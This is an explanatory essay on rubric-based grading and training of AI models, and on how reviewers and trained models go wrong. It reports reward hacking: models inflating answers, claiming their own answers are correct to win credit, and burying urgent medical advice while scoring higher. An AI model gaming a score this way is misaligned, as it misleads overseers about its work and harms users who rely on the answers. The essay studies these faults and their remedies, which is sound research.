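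A rubric written in advance can list both what a good answer should contain, as positive criteria, and the faults it should avoid, as negative criteria. Such a rubric resembles the scenarios that helped people review software requirements. But if the rubric's author overlooked the same thing as the writer, the rubric won't help an AI or human reviewer notice it.

### How AI reviewers differ from human checkers

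People keep checklists short mainly because human checkers get tired and skip items. A model doesn't get tired, and a program can make sure it skips nothing by sending it the work with one criterion at a time, each in a new conversation. A rubric for a model can therefore be longer, though each extra criterion still costs money.

The advantage largely disappears if the model gets the whole list at once. In Pan and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 was 82% accurate with one criterion at a time and 70% with the full list, even though its output included reasons both times. Peng and colleagues found that grouping criteria made little difference for research reports. But for the much longer coding records, every model they tested did worse with four or five criteria at once, often by more than ten percentage points.

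Huynh and colleagues found something similar to box-ticking. When GPT-4o and Llama answered all the yes-or-no questions about an answer together, they leaned heavily toward "yes". GPT-4o's tau with people's judgments was only 0.17, compared with 0.46 when it answered the questions separately. Answering "yes" several times may make another "yes" more likely, a kind of halo effect.

AI reviewers also accept weak evidence, as pilots do when they answer "checked" after glancing at the wrong dial. Peng and colleagues found that the models erred mainly by treating partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one case based on their data, the criterion required an AI assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant properly refused to show a user a secret key, but it quoted a hidden rule as its reason. The AI reviewer marked the criterion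 as met because the assistant had refused.

Whether AI reviewers are more often too strict or too lenient depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 was too strict about coding sessions but too lenient about research reports. The models in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were generally stricter than experts, probably because they treated partly met criteria as unmet. A company's correction for leniency on one project may therefore not suit its next.

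Asking an AI reviewer for its reasons before its mark usually helps. In Pan and colleagues' test of single criteria, this raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for GPT-4.1 and eight for a smaller model. But a model can reason correctly and still give the wrong mark. In an example from Han and Kim, an answer met a criterion only if it asked the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed an answer that consisted entirely of such questions, correctly explained that the answer broke the rule, and then marked the criterion as met.

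The double negative probably caused that error. Akyürek and colleagues avoid the problem by wording every criterion as something present in the answer and giving faults a negative weight. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the answer asks a follow-up question, and the formula applies the penalty.

Using several AI reviewers reduces some errors, as it does with people. Peng and colleagues had models vote repeatedly on the same case and found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. Repeated votes reduce a model's random variation but not its bias, and some models vary very little to begin with. When Han and Kim repeated AI reviews of news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its score 2% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed its score 25% of the time.

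A panel of different models can correct more. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models shared 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. This overlap is well above chance, though they call it surprisingly low. If these figures are the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors either one makes, equally accurate models with independent errors would share only about 4% and 7%. A panel of the three models will therefore be less accurate than one whose members err independently.

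Companies can test AI reviewers much more thoroughly than they can test people. An airport can insert only a limited number of weapon images into its screeners' X-rays, but a company can give an AI reviewer hundreds of answers that experts have already marked, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the rubric. Han and Kim collected nearly 130,000 AI reviews in a day for $237. The main expense is the experts' time, and the attorneys in *JUDGMENTBENCH* spent 242 hours on just 30 tasks.

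## What happens when AI systems are trained to satisfy a rubric?

AI developers use rubric scores to train models as well as to grade them. Training puts much more pressure on a rubric than grading does, because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score.

### How a score changes a model

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right and reward the model accordingly. Medical advice and research plans have no such test, so developers use a rubric instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, an AI reviewer marks each one against the criteria, and a program turns the marks into a score. The program then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The usual method compares each answer with the others in its group:

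advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four answers score 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is about 14 points, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely. A typical experiment repeats this for several hundred steps, with dozens of questions at each step.

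The model normally doesn't see the rubric. It comes to fit the rubric by trial and error, without any intention to deceive, unlike a dishonest manager who can read the auditing standards before preparing false invoices.

### The best results for rubric training

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer as a guide. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric gives 5 points for the correct formula, 5 for recommending a safe first dose, and fewer for details such as why the patient should not get the full amount at once.

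The researchers trained a small model on such rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on overall marks from 1 to 10 given without a rubric. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the test resembles the training. In a parallel experiment with science questions, rubric training raised scores on a difficult multiple-choice exam by up to 7%. That gain is smaller but more convincing, because longer answers can't raise a multiple-choice score.

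Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a form of structured judgment, in which the AI reviewer read the whole rubric and then gave one overall score. Having a program add up the marks worked less well.

Checklists also did well on everyday requests. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares several kinds of automatic feedback. Only checklist feedback improved the model on all five benchmarks, though a competing method did much better on one of them. In early trials, the model trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added to every checklist an item requiring a direct reply without unnecessary material.

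*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trained a model to write research plans that satisfied ten-item rubrics. Another language model had extracted the rubrics and research goals from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing the trained model's plans with those it produced before this training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated them 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the earlier plans. They also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

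The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and met more of the requirements, but preferred them only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility, because the plans had become more complicated. The AI reviewer was supposed to penalize wasted effort, but its efficiency marks for the plans kept rising while a stronger reviewer's marks fell.

Two precautions may explain much of the researchers' success. They limited plans to 750 words, and they used the model from step 100 of training, because after about step 120 its rising scores no longer matched the stronger reviewer's. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts judged how promising they looked.

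### Credit for criteria the answer did not meet

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen with rubrics. The AI reviewer may credit criteria that the answer did not meet, or the answer may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover.

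To study the first, they trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the same answers but was not used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

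With the weak reviewer, the share of new credit given for criteria that the panel thought the model had not met rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong reviewer, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. A better reviewer therefore prevented most, but not all, of the false credit.

The reviewers made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as crediting an answer that names a drug when the criterion also asks for the dose. They gave credit for things the answer only implied. They also gave credit to answers that were only on roughly the right topic. The weak reviewer gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but both made the three mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

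Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether an answer needs the required content to earn credit. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 70%.

A model can also earn credit by saying it has done the work, which closely resembles box-ticking. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on science questions increasingly praised its own answers as correct or complete. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75% of its answers. When the researchers told the same AI reviewer to give no credit for these claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. Like that of the hospitals that reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist, the model's record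 looked much better than its work. A second model, whose training began differently, rarely made such claims and kept nearly all of its score.

Developers can catch the problem by having a stronger reviewer check the model regularly, but this is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger reviewer. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak reviewer, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving, although the weak reviewer's scores kept rising.

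### Better marks for worse answers

The second kind of reward hacking can happen even if the reviewer marks every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong reviewer. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when it judged without the rubric.

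After training, the model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower for overall quality. This was partly because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain and only 9% for things it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that a good answer about diabetes includes, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. As training went on, the answers got longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

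Overall quality fell less than half as much with the stronger reviewer as with the weak one. But even a stronger reviewer cannot subtract points for a fault the rubric doesn't mention, and the original model still won most comparisons made without a rubric, in both science and medicine.

These results also make the HealthBench gains less impressive. Physicians wrote those criteria, but about three-quarters of the weight again goes to things the answer should contain, so a model can raise its score partly by writing longer answers that people would like less.

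Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same reversal with the same small model and similar data. After ordinary rubric training, the model's medical answers beat the original model's in only 11% of comparisons. They then changed the score so that it also depended on precision, the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary. With equal emphasis on the two parts, the calculation is:

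score = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

An answer that covers 90% of the rubric scores only 33% if just 20% of its sentences are correct and necessary. A shorter answer that covers 80% of the rubric scores 69% if 60% of its sentences are correct and necessary. After training on this kind of score, the model won 68% of the comparisons. Its answers covered about as much of the rubric as before and were less than half as long.

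This is the largest improvement any of these remedies achieved in comparisons made without a rubric. But the remedy counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps satisfy a criterion, so a response loses points for a useful warning that the rubric's author forgot to include.

### Minor items that outweigh the critical one

Adding up points also lets minor items make up for a serious omission. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in her six-week-old baby. The rubric gives 5 points for telling her to have the baby examined immediately, 2 for explaining how to take a temperature, 2 for advice on feeding, 2 for listing symptoms to watch for, and 1 for a reassuring tone. An answer that includes everything except the first item scores 7/12 (58%), while one that only tells her to have the baby examined immediately scores 5/12 (42%). If the model writes both, training makes the first,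 more dangerous answer more likely.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how easily models can exploit a rubric. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training on the usual weighted sum of rubric scores, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care.

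To fix this, the researchers divided each rubric into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. They also added a condition to each group that canceled its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows the results for one small model. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

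| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with canceling conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered just under a third of the lost appropriateness without reducing coverage, while shortening the answers hardly helped. But every rubric-trained model remained far below the original in appropriateness. Points from different groups are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing others. A model trained to imitate example answers reached 66.3 for appropriateness, but it did worse than the original on multiple-choice exams in medicine and science.

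Suppose that, in the fever example, the advice to have the baby examined is grouped with the instructions for taking a temperature, and the other three items form a second group. The answer that omits the critical advice now scores 5/12 instead of 7/12, and adding the advice would raise its score by 7 points instead of 5. But grouping falls short when an answer contains only the critical advice. That answer scores zero because it lacks the temperature instructions.

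*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that gives an answer no credit if it fails an essential criterion. The two fever answers would then score 0 and 5/12, which puts them in the right order. However, someone has to identify the essential criteria correctly, and a single mistake by the reviewer can reduce a good answer's score to zero. If the model nearly always fails an essential criterion, nearly all its answers score zero and it has little to learn from.

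One overall score did about as well as the rewritten groups, and it was also the better method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Meehl's successors would instead expect a fixed formula to combine the marks better than an overall judgment. But Sarbin's formula predicted the grades of students who had not adapted to it. A formula that works well on such ordinary cases can work badly on answers that training has shaped to fit it.

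### Hiding criteria and searching for loopholes

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a habit that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, earns credit only some of the time. Employers use surprise inspections for a similar reason, to stop staff from preparing only for what they know the inspector will check.

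In ordinary training on medical questions, scores from a stronger reviewer peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while scores from the reviewer used in training kept rising to 72%. Hiding about half of the criteria raised the stronger reviewer's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Hiding 60% made the medical results slightly worse than hiding none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

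Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points in ordinary training. The peaks were about equally high, so a developer who can afford a stronger reviewer could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. The method also cannot help with faults not covered by the rubric, since no random selection of its criteria would include them.

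Hiding criteria at random also works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward clear headings and each has a separate 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by hiding similar criteria together.

A rubric's author can also look for loopholes before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the answer is bad. A third then revises the rubric to catch the fault. For example, a rubric might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. The revised rubric would also check the location.

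The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher 70% of the time, the repaired rubrics 77%, and the best rival method 74%. Models trained on the repaired rubrics beat those trained on rival rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also did best when the comparisons corrected for length, which suggests that they did not win only by writing more.

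Accuracy rose less, to 72%, when the AI model only described possible faults in the rubric instead of writing the bad answer. Software reviewers similarly found more when they had to produce something than when they answered a general question. But the method can find only loopholes that the attacking model thinks of, and a model in training may discover others. If the AI judge wrongly calls a good answer bad, the revision makes the rubric worse. The evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect, because the researchers did not track whether scores and quality diverged during training.

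### When the stronger reviewer is wrong

Most of these findings depend on a stronger AI reviewer, which can also be wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. Two models compared answers from before and after rubric training, without seeing a rubric. They preferred the original model this often:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
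| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

One reviewer nearly always thought that training had improved the science answers, and the other nearly always thought it had made them worse. A researcher who used only one reviewer could have confidently reported either result, depending on which reviewer they used. Both reviewers thought that training had made the medical answers worse but improved the writing, so rubric training is not always harmful.

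Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger reviewer is not ground truth, but they have a good argument for trusting the pattern they found. A reviewer that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount cannot make scores rise and then fall. However, its errors might change as the answers change. A reviewer that marks down long answers, for example, would give lower scores as a model became wordier, even if patients found the extra detail useful.

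Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on individual criteria and found that the panel agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. This supports their findings about false credit more than those about overall quality, for which the panel had no criteria.

Human experts compared complete answers only in the co-scientist study, and they preferred the trained model. The study's word limit and early stopping may have prevented the damage seen elsewhere, or the experts may have liked detailed plans more than an AI reviewer would. Physicians could help settle this by comparing medical answers from before and after rubric training, without knowing which model wrote them. If they, like the AI reviewers, preferred the original model's answers, the reversal would be much harder to dismiss as a quirk of AI reviewers.
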